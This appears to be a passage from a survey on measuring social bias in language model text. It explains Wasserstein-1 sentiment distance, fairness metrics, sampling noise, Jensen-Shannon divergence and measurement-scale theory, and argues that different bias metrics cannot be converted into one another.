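Each prompt comes from a template with a gap, such as "My friend is a/an ___, and we". Huang and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of three attributes and filled the gaps with 29 occupations, 10 countries or 34 first names. A language model then wrote 1,000 continuations of each prompt, and a classifier scored each continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). If scores differ systematically between two prompts from the same template, the difference must come from the swapped term, which can change what the model writes or directly affect the classifier's score.

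The average distance between groups depends on which terms are compared. Huang and colleagues first tried a long list of countries and kept the ten that drew the most positive or most negative text, including Denmark, Iceland, Syria and Libya. The average distance over these ten is probably larger than the average over all countries.

A distance of zero isn't always desirable. Text about a sheriff should differ from text about a designer. When Huang and colleagues applied one of their debiasing methods too strongly, the model wrote almost the same irrelevant text about both, so they also measured whether the continuations still related to the prompt.

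### The Wasserstein-1 distance

Suppose a model writes three continuations about a baker, with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and three about an accountant, with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. To compute the Wasserstein-1 distance, sort both lists and pair the lowest score with the lowest, the middle with the middle and the highest with the highest. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and their average is 0.17. No other pairing has a smaller average. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the general definition is

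$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,|x-y|$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all the ways of pairing scores from $P$ with scores from $Q$.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, proved that the distance has a second meaning when scores lie between 0 and 1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and call every text that scores above it positive. Each group then has a positive rate, and the distance is the gap between the two rates, averaged over all possible thresholds:

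$$W_1(P,Q)=\int_0^1\left|\Pr(S_P>\tau)-\Pr(S_Q>\tau)\right|d\tau$$

Here $S_P$ and $S_Q$ are the scores of random texts from the two groups. The six continuations above give the same answer by this route:

| Threshold | Baker texts above it | Accountant texts above it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
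| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The gap is one third across half of the range and zero elsewhere, so it averages one sixth, or 0.17. The two calculations agree because a text whose score moves from 0.1 to 0.3 changes its label at every threshold in between, and those thresholds make up a fifth of the range.

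GPT-2's distance of 0.13 between baker and accountant therefore means that the share of texts counted as positive differs by 13 percentage points, averaged over all thresholds. Unlike BOLD, the Wasserstein distance does not require a single threshold, but it gives a threshold of 0.02 as much weight as one of 0.5.

### Comparing groups in pairs or with everyone

With more than two groups or more than one template, there are many distances to summarize. Huang and colleagues do this in two ways. Their individual fairness metric compares every pair of terms within each template and averages the results:

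$$\text{I.F.}=\frac{2}{M\,|\mathcal{A}|\,(|\mathcal{A}|-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ \sum_{\{a,b\}\subset\mathcal{A}}W_1\!\left(P_a^m,P_b^m\right)$$

$M$ is the number of templates, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of terms, and $P_a^m$ is the distribution of scores for term $a$ in template $m$. For the 29 occupations, the metric averages 4,060 distances.

The group fairness metric pools each group's texts from all the templates and compares them with the texts of all groups together:

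$$\text{G.F.}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}W_1\!\left(P_a,P_*\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of groups, $P_a$ covers all of group $a$'s texts, and $P_*$ covers the texts of all groups. Each occupation and each country is its own group, and the first names form two groups, female and male.

The two metrics can give different numbers for the same texts. If there are two groups of equal size, each makes up half the pool, so its distance from the pool is half its distance from the other group. A pairwise distance of 0.13 in a single template would become 0.065. Pooling texts across templates can also hide differences. If every baker text scores 0.7 and every accountant text 0.5 in one template, and the scores are reversed in a second template, the individual metric is 0.2 and the group metric is 0.

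Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, classify the two metrics as a pairwise comparison and a background comparison, within a general scheme for fairness metrics. A pairwise comparison is suited to showing whether groups differ from one another, while a background comparison can show whether a group's results differ from the model's general behaviour. They also recommend reporting each group's result, because an average understates a problem that affects only a few groups. For example, if nine of ten countries have identical results and the tenth is 0.5 away from them, the average pairwise distance is only 0.1.

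### The classifier's scale

Huang and colleagues scored the texts with three classifiers: Google's commercial sentiment service, a neural network based on the language model BERT, and a simple count of positive and negative opinion words. They included the word count because trained classifiers may have learned biases about the groups. On 100 sentences that people had also rated, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.75 for Google's service, 0.79 for the BERT-based network and 0.67 for the word count. The raters agreed with one another only moderately.

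A rank correlation shows whether a classifier puts texts in the right order, but the Wasserstein distance also depends on the spacing between their scores. Suppose a second classifier outputs the square of the first one's score. The texts stay in the same order, so the rank correlation with human ratings doesn't change. But a shift from 0.2 to 0.3 becomes a shift from 0.04 to 0.09, which halves the distance, while a shift from 0.7 to 0.8 becomes one from 0.49 to 0.64, which increases it by half.

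Even a change of unit alters the distance. On the −1 to 1 scale of Google's service, the baker and the accountant would be 0.26 apart instead of 0.13. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their fairness scores differ between classifiers because the scales differ, but all three classifiers measured less bias after debiasing.

In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) consider this sensitivity to scale an advantage. Their examples include incomes, where a measure of inequality should grow with the gap in money. But sentiment has no natural unit like the dollar, so the spacing of the scores depends on how the classifier was built.

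### Information the distance discards

The distance has no sign, so swapping the baker and the accountant leaves it at 0.13. A reader has to look at the scores to see which occupation gets the more negative text. Most fairness metrics have this limitation. Czarnowska and colleagues found that only two of 15 metrics that work for more than two groups were signed.

Miroshnikov and colleagues recover the direction by splitting the distance into the movement that favours one group and the movement that favours the other. The difference between the two parts is the difference between the groups' average scores. Suppose every text about one group scores 0.5, while half of the texts about another group score 0.3 and half score 0.7. The distance is 0.2, with 0.1 in each direction, so the averages are equal even though the second group gets more extreme text.

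The distance also doesn't depend on where on the scale a shift happens. A shift from 0.2 to 0.3 counts the same as one from 0.7 to 0.8, although the first makes negative texts milder and the second makes positive texts warmer. If the harm lies mostly in hostile text, the two shifts aren't equally important.

The distance also doesn't distinguish a small change in every text from a large change in a few. One model might lower every score by 0.1 when the group changes. Another might leave nine scores in ten unchanged and move the tenth from entirely positive to entirely negative. Both distances are 0.1, but the second model's users will occasionally see a much more negative text.

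### Sampling noise

A distance can't be negative, so when two groups have identical distributions, random differences between the samples can only push the estimate above zero. Suppose the scores for both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a threshold $\tau$, the difference between the two observed positive rates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\tau(1-\tau)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses per group. For a large sample, averaging the absolute difference over all thresholds gives

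$$\mathbb{E}[W_1]\approx\int_0^1\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\tau(1-\tau)}{n}}\;d\tau=\frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{4\sqrt{n}}\approx\frac{0.44}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Responses per group | Expected distance between identical groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |

The value for one response is exact, since two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by one third on average. Real scores aren't spread evenly, so the noise is smaller if they cluster around one value and larger if they are concentrated at both ends.

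With 1,000 continuations each, the distance of 0.13 between baker and accountant is about nine times what noise alone would produce. Truong and colleagues' distance of 0.8 is much weaker evidence because it comes from a single pair of responses. Even if the model treated both occupations identically, two scores drawn from an even spread would differ by at least 0.8 about 4% of the time, and more often if the classifier tends to give extreme scores. Truong and colleagues specify 50 repetitions of the prompt, so the 0.8 is only an example of the calculation.

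Noise also affects how well the debiasing appears to have worked. Huang and colleagues trained a model further, penalizing it when changing the group term changed the sentiment predicted from the model's internal state. Human raters then scored 50 sentences per prompt from the original and the debiased model as 0, 0.5 or 1. The distance between designer and accountant fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and that between Libya and Iceland from 0.291 to 0.155.

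With 50 sentences and three possible scores, samples from identical distributions would have an expected distance of roughly 0.05 to 0.08, depending on how many sentences are neutral. The occupations' final distance of 0.056 is therefore compatible with no remaining difference between them, and the drop from 0.333 is too large to be noise. The result for the countries is less certain, with a final distance two to three times the expected noise and a drop that could be due in good part to chance.

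Averaging over many pairs doesn't remove this upward bias, because no distance can be negative and offset the others. With 1,000 evenly spread scores per prompt, a perfectly fair model would have an individual fairness score of about 0.014, regardless of the number of pairs. Its group fairness score for occupations would be lower, about 0.003, because that metric pools ten templates and compares larger samples.

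Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in six common summaries of how a model's performance varies between groups, such as the gap between the best and worst groups. They proved it for some of the summaries and used simulations for the rest. For the variance between groups, the size of the error has a simple formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

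$K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s result. Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the bias. Without the correction, splitting the same 5,000 people into more groups makes a model look less fair, because each group's result becomes noisier.

Calculating a margin of error for the result requires a further correction. Analysts often use bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the observed data and measuring how much the result varies. These samples contain noise from both the original data and the redrawing. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no real differences, the standard 95% intervals never included the true value of zero, even with the correction above. After they corrected for both sources of noise, over 99% of the intervals included zero. On a standard dataset of incomes, the uncorrected intervals indicated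 differences in a model's true positive rate by race and age, while the corrected intervals included zero.

Their correction applies to the variance and can't simply be subtracted from a Wasserstein distance. *A Central Limit Theorem for $L_p$ transportation cost* (2018) provides a statistical test for such distances and applies it to fairness. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) offers a way to estimate performance reliably even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Researchers who study generated text can usually generate more of it. They can also measure the noise directly by running the same prompt twice and computing the distance between the two batches. Collecting more human ratings is harder.

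### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Other researchers compare distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how easily one could tell which distribution a value came from. It is defined as

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,R)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,R),\qquad D(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{R(i)}$$

where $R$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and $i$ runs over the possible values. The result is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum when they have no values in common. That maximum is 1 if the logarithm has base 2. With natural logarithms it is about 0.69, the logarithm of 2, which is the upper limit given in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of image retrieval. Even a single divergence can therefore have two units.

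The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats scores as separate categories and ignores how far apart they are. Three invented pairs of groups show how little it has to do with the Wasserstein distance:

| Scores of group A | Scores of group B | Wasserstein-1 distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | All 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All 0 | All 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 40% 0, 60% 1 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

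The first and third pairs have the same Wasserstein distance, but the divergence is at its maximum for the first and close to zero for the third. No formula can convert one measure into the other, because pairs with the same value on one can differ on the other. The divergence also depends on how the analyst groups the scores. If 0.5 and 0.6 fall into the same category, the first pair's divergence drops from 1 to 0.

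A similar conflict appears in real data. Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025), in *BIPOLAR*, asked five models to rate the sentiment of matching statements about Russia and Ukraine from 0 to 100. Llama 3 had the smallest average gap between the countries, but six categories of statements had notably high divergence. Claude 3.5 favoured Ukraine by a similar amount in almost every category, but none of its divergences was large. Llama 3 therefore looks least biased by the average gap but worse than Claude 3.5 by the divergence. This may be partly because the models mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a small shift from one common score to the next barely changes the average but can produce a large divergence.

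The Jensen–Shannon divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show the direction of a difference. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which compares models' survey answers with people's, adds a signed measure that does. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) also adds one to compare the adjectives in stories written for boys and girls.

Researchers also apply the divergence to different kinds of data. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) compares the scores a model gives in one language with its scores in all languages, while *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares the word frequencies of marked and unmarked groups. Using the same formula doesn't make a divergence of 0.1 between scores equivalent to one of 0.1 between word frequencies.

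## Where conversion from one metric to another fails

Suppose model A has 14 marked words and a sentiment distance of 0.02, while model B has 3 marked words and a distance of 0.15. A does worse on marked words, but B does worse on sentiment. An auditor can't determine which model is worse overall by adding up each model's two numbers or by using a formula to convert marked words into distance, and these methods fail for different reasons.

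### Scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members debated for seven years without agreeing, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds. Stevens was a psychologist, and the committee had argued over a loudness scale he had helped to create. He sorted scales by their admissible transformations, which are the changes one can make to the numbers without losing anything they express:

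| Scale type | Example | Admissible transformations | What the numbers express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Footballers' shirt numbers | Any swap of labels | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | A new unit and a new zero | Order and differences |
| Ratio | Length | A new unit | Order, differences and ratios |

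Stevens classed counts as ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, put them in a separate category, absolute scales, because someone counting the people in a room has no unit or zero to choose.

Suppes and Zinnes also proposed that a statement containing measurements is meaningful if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. Suppose yesterday's high was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F. Today's high is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit, but 1.15 times yesterday's in Celsius (43.3 °C compared with 37.8 °C). "Today is 1.10 times as hot" is therefore meaningless unless you name the scale, and even then the ratio mostly reflects where Fahrenheit puts its zero. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the reasoning with lengths. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so an analyst should use only statistics that don't depend on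 which one was chosen.

### The scale type of each metric

Marked words can be counted, so it is meaningful to say that A's list has 11 more than B's. But claiming that A stereotypes almost five times as much as B requires each marked word to add the same amount of stereotyping, and "shirt" and "petite" clearly don't. Although the count is an absolute scale for the length of a list, it may not even be an ordinal scale for stereotyping.

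The number of marked words also depends on the cut-off of 1.96. Changing the cut-off is different from changing a unit, because the new counts cannot be calculated from the old ones. Suppose A's 14 marked words all have z-scores between 2 and 2.5, while B's 3 all score above 5. With a cut-off of 2.58, another conventional choice, A has no marked words and B still has three.

The sentiment distance is a ratio scale if the classifier's scores form an interval scale. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them, and changing the unit multiplies every distance by the same number. B's distance would then be 7.5 times A's in any unit.

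The scores probably do not form an interval scale. Huang and colleagues compared their classifiers with human raters by rank correlation, which tests only the order of the scores. The spacing between scores differs a great deal from program to program. Their simplest classifier divides the number of positive opinion words by the number of all opinion words, so a text with one positive word and a text with ten both score 1 if they contain no other opinion words. On VADER, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a text that uses "good" once scores 0.72 and one that uses it ten times scores 0.99. The difference between the two texts is zero on one scale and 0.27 on the other, so changing the unit and zero point cannot convert one scale into the other.

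If sentiment scores are only ordinal, comparing two distances is risky because a different spacing of the scores could make the smaller distance larger. Only a distance of zero is safe, since identical sets of scores remain identical under any spacing. Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were strictly ordinal, but that averaging scores on them often gave fruitful results, with errors that depend on how unequal the steps are. On this view, a distance of 0.02 would probably remain smaller than one of 0.15 if the spacing were moderately uneven, but a distance of 0.12 might not.

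Psycholinguistic norms produce signed scores around a chosen neutral point. If two texts have average valence ratings of 6 and 7 on the original scale from 1 to 9, the second scores 1.17 times as high as the first. Dhamala and colleagues move neutral from 5 to 0 and rescale the ratings to run from −1 to 1, so the scores become 0.25 and 0.5 and the second text scores twice as high. Both ratios come from the same ratings, so neither is meaningful unless 5 is a true zero for pleasantness. For ordinary averages, the difference between the texts is safer to use because it is an eighth of the full range on both scales. But with BOLD's weighted average, moving the zero can even reverse the order of two texts, so the choice of neutral point affects every result.

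### Adding the two results

Model A has 14 marked words and a distance of 0.02, and model B has 3 marked words and a distance of 0.15. Adding the two metrics gives 14.02 for A and 3.15 for B, so B looks much better. If each model's texts contain 1,000 different words and the auditor reports marked words as a share of that vocabulary, the shares are 0.014 for A and 0.003 for B. The totals are then 0.034 for A and 0.153 for B, so A looks much better.

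Someone might object that a count has a natural unit and the auditor should have left it alone. The order also flips if only the sentiment scale changes:

| How the auditor expresses the results | Total for A | Total for B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words, sentiment from 0 to 1 | 14.02 | 3.15 | B |
| Share of 1,000 words, sentiment from 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.153 | A |
| Number of words, sentiment from 0 to 100 | 16 | 18 | A |

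The texts and the models are the same in every row. Suppes and Zinnes consider a similar case, the sum of a person's weight and height, and find that statements about it are generally meaningless because the units of weight and height can be changed independently. They attribute the problem to this free choice of units, not to the mixing of unlike properties. The sum would be meaningful if both scales had fixed units and only their zeros could move.

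Adding two metrics always sets an exchange rate between them, even if nobody chose it. If one marked word counts for an amount *k* of distance, the totals are 14*k* + 0.02 for A and 3*k* + 0.15 for B. They are equal when *k* is 0.13/11, or about 0.012. B is better at any higher rate and A at any lower one. Adding the raw numbers sets *k* to 1, which makes one marked word as bad as the largest possible distance, where every text about one group is entirely negative and every text about the other is entirely positive. Counting marked words as a share of the vocabulary sets *k* to 0.001. Rescaling both metrics to a common range sets another rate.

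Multiplying the two results avoids the problem of units. The product is 0.28 for A and 0.45 for B, and A's is lower whatever the units. But if an auditor squares the count first, the products are 3.92 for A and 1.35 for B, and that order doesn't depend on the units either. Both formulas pass the test for meaningfulness, yet they rank A and B in opposite orders. Suppes and Zinnes acknowledge that their test may be necessary but not sufficient, so passing it doesn't show that a formula measures stereotyping.

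### Opposite orders

Agreeing on units would settle the arithmetic but wouldn't produce a conversion. Let *f* be a formula that turns a number of marked words into the equivalent sentiment distance. If both metrics measure the amount of stereotyping, more marked words should mean more distance, so *f*(14) has to be larger than *f*(3). But *f*(14) would have to be 0.02 to fit model A's scores and *f*(3) would have to be 0.15 to fit model B's, so no formula that preserves order can fit both models.

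One metric can be converted to another only if both rank items in the same order, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do with temperatures. Measurement error can also reverse a ranking, so a reversal matters only if it is larger than that error. With a thousand continuations per prompt, noise would add only about 0.01 to a distance, so it can't explain a gap of 0.13.

With only two models to compare, *f* could still be a formula that converts more marked words into less distance. A third model with 2 marked words and a distance of 0.01 would rule this out, because distance would have to rise between 2 and 3 words and then fall between 3 and 14. A fourth model with 14 marked words and a distance of 0.30 would rule out every formula, because *f* would have to convert 14 words into both 0.02 and 0.30.

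Measurements in different units can be converted when a consistent relationship links them. A liquid thermometer converts temperature into length because its liquid expands by nearly the same amount with each degree. Suppes and Zinnes show that it is meaningful to claim that two ratio scales are proportional, since changing either unit only changes the constant. The two models show no such consistency. A has 0.0014 of distance per marked word, while B has 0.05, which is 35 times as much.

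An auditor could still use one metric to predict the other if the two tended to rise together across many models. Experiments are needed to find out how closely they agree, and a correlation wouldn't show how much distance corresponds to one marked word in a particular model.

### Six sources of mismatch

The three metrics differ in at least six ways. Some of these differences would disappear if researchers agreed on a convention, but others reflect different ideas of what stereotyping is.

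| | Marked words | Sentiment distance | Psycholinguistic norms | Can a convention remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Words | Points on the classifier's scale | Points on a rating scale | Yes, but the result is only a shared label |
| Zero | No word passes the test | Identical distributions | Neutral language | Mostly |
| Direction | Towards words the group has more of | None | Pleasant or unpleasant, more or less fear | Only partly |
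| Object scored | A collection of texts | A pair of prompts | A single text | Yes |
| Comparison group | A default chosen in advance | Every other term, or all terms together | None required | Yes in the arithmetic, no in the meaning |
| Feature of language | Distinctive words | Tone | Emotional ratings of words | No |

Researchers can express any of the three metrics as a percentage of its maximum, but this does not give the metrics a common unit, because 10% of a vocabulary and 10% of a sentiment scale are amounts of different things.

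A zero on the norms means that a text is emotionally neutral; it doesn't measure differences between groups. If one group's average is subtracted from another's, zero means "no difference", as it does on the other two metrics. But even a model that treats both groups alike usually won't score exactly zero. Random variation keeps a sentiment distance above zero, and with 1,000 different words and a weak prior, chance alone could produce about 25 marked words, more than A and B have together. The example therefore assumes a strong prior, which makes chance findings rarer. Researchers can estimate the scores expected by chance by randomly shuffling the group labels and running each metric again, then report how far the real result lies above them.

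**Direction.** A sentiment distance can be given a sign by checking which group has the higher average, but that sign wouldn't mean the same thing as a word being marked. On the norms, a plus means that a text is more pleasant, whereas a word is marked because it appears more in the group's texts than in the default group's, however pleasant it is. More pleasant text about a group isn't necessarily less stereotyped.

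The difference in what the metrics score is mostly a matter of study design. A researcher can collect one set of texts, compute all three metrics on it, and summarize each as one number per pair of groups. The researcher still has to make choices about the summary, such as whether to average over templates or pool them.

The marked-words method compares each group with a socially dominant default, which suits Cheng and colleagues' definition of stereotypes as reinforcing a social hierarchy. A sentiment distance from the same default is easy to compute, but Huang and colleagues' pairwise metric treats every occupation or country alike and assumes no hierarchy. Dhamala and colleagues use the original Wikipedia sentences as a baseline to test whether models are more biased than human writers. A researcher who applies one comparison to all three metrics therefore also chooses one definition of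 stereotyping.

Suppose a researcher runs both metrics on the same 180 texts, 90 about a group and 90 about its default, so that the metrics differ only in the feature of language they measure. Every text about the group contains the word "great", no text about the default does, and the texts have no other emotional words. The only marked word is "great". VADER gives the group's texts 0.62 and the default's texts 0, which is a distance of 0.31 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

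Suppose the texts about the group contain 14 distinctive words with no emotional rating, such as "hijab" and "braids". One metric gives 14 marked words and the other gives a distance of zero, and both results are correct. No choice of units, zero point or comparison group can reconcile them, because the first metric depends on which words differ and the second on how positive the words are.

Real descriptions resemble the second case. Cheng and colleagues ran VADER on their personas and found average scores of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, out of a maximum of 1. The marked words in their main table averaged only 0.05, and none was negative, so most of them apparently carry little or no sentiment. When nearly all texts score close to the maximum, the difference between groups' scores is likely to be small, however different the words used to describe them. A model tuned to be pleasant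 about everyone could therefore look like model A.

Truong and colleagues similarly treat marked words as capturing misrepresentation and exclusion, the sentiment metric as capturing positive or negative associations, and the norms as capturing associations with emotions. They warn that even a perfectly unbiased sentiment classifier could miss patronizing praise. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, because the gap would be in what sentiment covers.

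### Comparing things without a common unit

Even though no amount of one metric equals an amount of the other, it may still be possible to compare model A with model B. People often compare things that share no unit. Someone choosing a flat may weigh an extra bedroom against a longer commute and decide that one flat is better overall, without believing that bedrooms convert into minutes.

Philosophers have studied this difference in connection with values. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable if no single unit measures both, and calls two items incomparable if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other positive relation ranks them. Incommensurable things can still be comparable, because one can be better than the other without being better by any definite amount, as in a list of priorities. Writers use the terms differently,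 and Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, keep "incommensurable" for cases where neither item is better and the two aren't equally good.

The marked-word count and the sentiment distance are incommensurable in Chang's terms. Truong and colleagues are right to call the scales "fundamentally incomparable" if they mean that the scales lack a common unit, but nothing about the scales supports the stronger claim that no one could ever have grounds for judging one model worse than another.

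A rough conversion rate is sometimes enough to compare two models. Chang describes comparisons that use an imprecise unit, such as a range of values instead of a single one. Suppose the auditor is confident only that one marked word is worth between 0.001 and 0.005 in distance. The two models tie at about 0.012, so A is better at every rate in her range. If her range were 0.005 to 0.05, it would include the tie, and she couldn't choose between the models. The method makes the strong assumption that each additional word is equally bad.

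Such a rate expresses a preference. Two auditors can disagree about how bad a marked word is without either making a measurement error, whereas a formula that converts Celsius into Fahrenheit is correct or incorrect for everyone. An organization could also stipulate a rate. Chang notes that Aristotle, who denied that money measures all values, thought a stipulated currency might still serve for practical purposes. If a regulator decreed that each marked word counts as 0.005, the resulting scores would be clear and reproducible, but they would still depend on the regulator's decision, and it would be a mistake to read them as a discovery about stereotyping.

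Every comparison also needs what Chang calls a covering consideration, the respect in which one item is better or worse than another. Two paintings may be comparable in market value but not in beauty. A comparison makes no sense if the covering consideration doesn't suit the items, as in Chang's example of comparing the number four with dreams for tastiness. The question "Are 14 marked words worse than a distance of 0.15?" is incomplete until someone specifies worse for whom and in what use.

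The answer can then depend on the use. Truong and colleagues suggest that marked physical descriptions might be very harmful in a creative writing assistant for young people, but matter less in healthcare, where equal care takes priority. For emotional ratings, they expect high levels of disgust and fear towards a marginalized group to be alarming in a job-screening system, but less so in a creative writing system, which is supposed to express a range of emotions. An auditor might therefore prefer B for the young writers, because it has fewer marked words, and A for a use in which hostile text causes most of the harm.

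Some evidence suggests that people without technical training can make such judgments. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 26 people with no expertise in AI assessed the fairness of a credit-rating system. They decided which characteristics the system should treat fairly, matched each with a metric, set thresholds and ranked their choices by priority. They considered many characteristics that the law doesn't protect, and their thresholds varied but were generally stricter than those experts commonly use. Some preferred to design their own metrics.

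The study shows that people can rank unlike fairness concerns when they have a concrete decision in front of them, but it doesn't provide a way to convert one stereotyping metric into another. A ranking gives only an order of importance. The metrics in a credit-rating system also have much more in common than a word list and a sentiment distance do, because they mostly compare shares of people who receive a good or bad outcome.

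### When neither model is better

An auditor may consider everything and still find neither model better. A small change can test whether the two are equally bad. Suppose a new version of A has 13 marked words instead of 14 and the same distance, so it is slightly better than A. If A and B were exactly equal, the new version would also be better than B. Many people would hesitate to say that it is, since removing one word hardly seems enough to settle such a difficult choice. Their hesitation suggests that A and B were never equal, which philosophers call the small improvement argument.

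Philosophers disagree about how models A and B are related. Some think they are incomparable. Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity, in which two items are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. John Broome and others attribute such cases to vagueness. "Worse" has no sharp boundary, just as "bald" has none, so it may be indeterminate which model is worse. Others think that one model is worse but the auditor doesn't know enough to tell which.

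The disagreement affects how a developer should choose between the models. Under the theory of rational choice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximization, the developer may pick any option that isn't worse than another, so releasing either model is justified. Optimization, a stricter theory, requires an option that is at least as good as every other, so neither choice is justified.

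The lenient rule can lead to a worse model over successive updates. Suppose the developer replaces A with B, since B isn't worse, and later replaces B with model C, which has 16 marked words and a distance of 0.03. C may not seem worse than B either, but it is worse than A on both metrics. Broome answers such cases by saying that choosing B over A also means choosing B over anything worse than A. Applied to model releases, this would require the developer to compare each new version with all the earlier ones, and to reject C because it is worse than A.

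## What happens when several metrics are run on the same models

Models A and B are invented, so their opposite rankings show only what could happen. When researchers have run several bias metrics on real models, the results have usually agreed weakly. Some studies apply two metrics to the same texts. Others use different prompts for each metric, so a disagreement can come from the prompts as easily as from the metrics. None of the studies discussed here ran all three metrics from the case study on one model.

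### Two metrics on the same texts

The VADER check on the GPT personas comes closest to testing marked words against sentiment. Cheng and colleagues found average scores of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.15. Because the differences between the 15 groups' averages are part of this overall variation, the standard deviation of those averages can't exceed 0.15 for GPT-3.5, or 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is probably much lower, since it would reach that limit only if all the personas within each group had the same score. A classifier could still tell the groups apart by their words.

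VADER tends to score long texts higher, which explains part of the high averages. The rest comes from what the models wrote. GPT-4's marked words for Latina women include "vibrant", "curvaceous" and "rhythm", which Cheng and colleagues connect to tropicalism, a trope that reduces Latina women to bright colours, music and sexuality. The method gave similar results on short stories, where "martial arts" was a marked phrase for Asian characters. Apart from explicit labels, the default groups' only marked words were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

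Cheng and colleagues suggest one possible cause. OpenAI published a rubric for the people who rate its models' outputs, and the criterion closest to stereotyping was whether a text denigrates a protected class, so flattering stereotypes would pass. Cheng and colleagues add that OpenAI's documentation covers different models from the ones they tested, so the cause remains uncertain.

BOLD also applies several metrics to the same texts. All its gender prompts are about actors, so differences between men's and women's professions don't affect the results. Among GPT-2's completions, the texts about women reportedly scored higher on negative regard (0.33 against 0.279), while anger, sadness and fear were more common in the texts about men. These results are compatible because regard and emotion are different qualities of a text, but a reader who saw only the regard scores would conclude that GPT-2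 treats women worse, and one who saw only the emotion scores might conclude the opposite. The regard gap is also small given that the classifier mislabelled about a fifth of its test texts.

### Rankings that change with the method

The first comparisons of bias metrics used word embeddings, an older technology. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, 2021) compared a bias test for word embeddings with the bias of systems built on them. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar comparison on 19 language models, mostly versions of BERT and GPT-2, and found limited agreement. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle and colleagues, 2022) raised similar doubts about more metrics. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended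 Language Generation* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2022) showed that metrics for generated text can give contradictory results when the prompts or sampling settings change.

More recent studies ask whether an auditor who switches methods would still pick the same model. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked five models: Flan-T5-XL, Granite 3 8B, Mistral Large and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They used three methods:

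- **Question answering.** The score is the model's accuracy on the gender and nationality questions in BBQ.
- **A language model as judge.** Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers to about 350 leading questions per category, such as why men are so bad with kids. The score depends on how many answers the judge rated as biased.
- **Sentiment distance.** The score is based on the largest Wasserstein-1 distance between any two groups, with templates and a classifier modelled on the work of Huang and colleagues.

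For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment, while Mistral Large did well only on BBQ. For gender, Flan-T5-XL came first with the judge and last on sentiment. Results also varied between categories within a single method. Llama 3.1 8B ranked above average with the judge for nationality but below average for gender.

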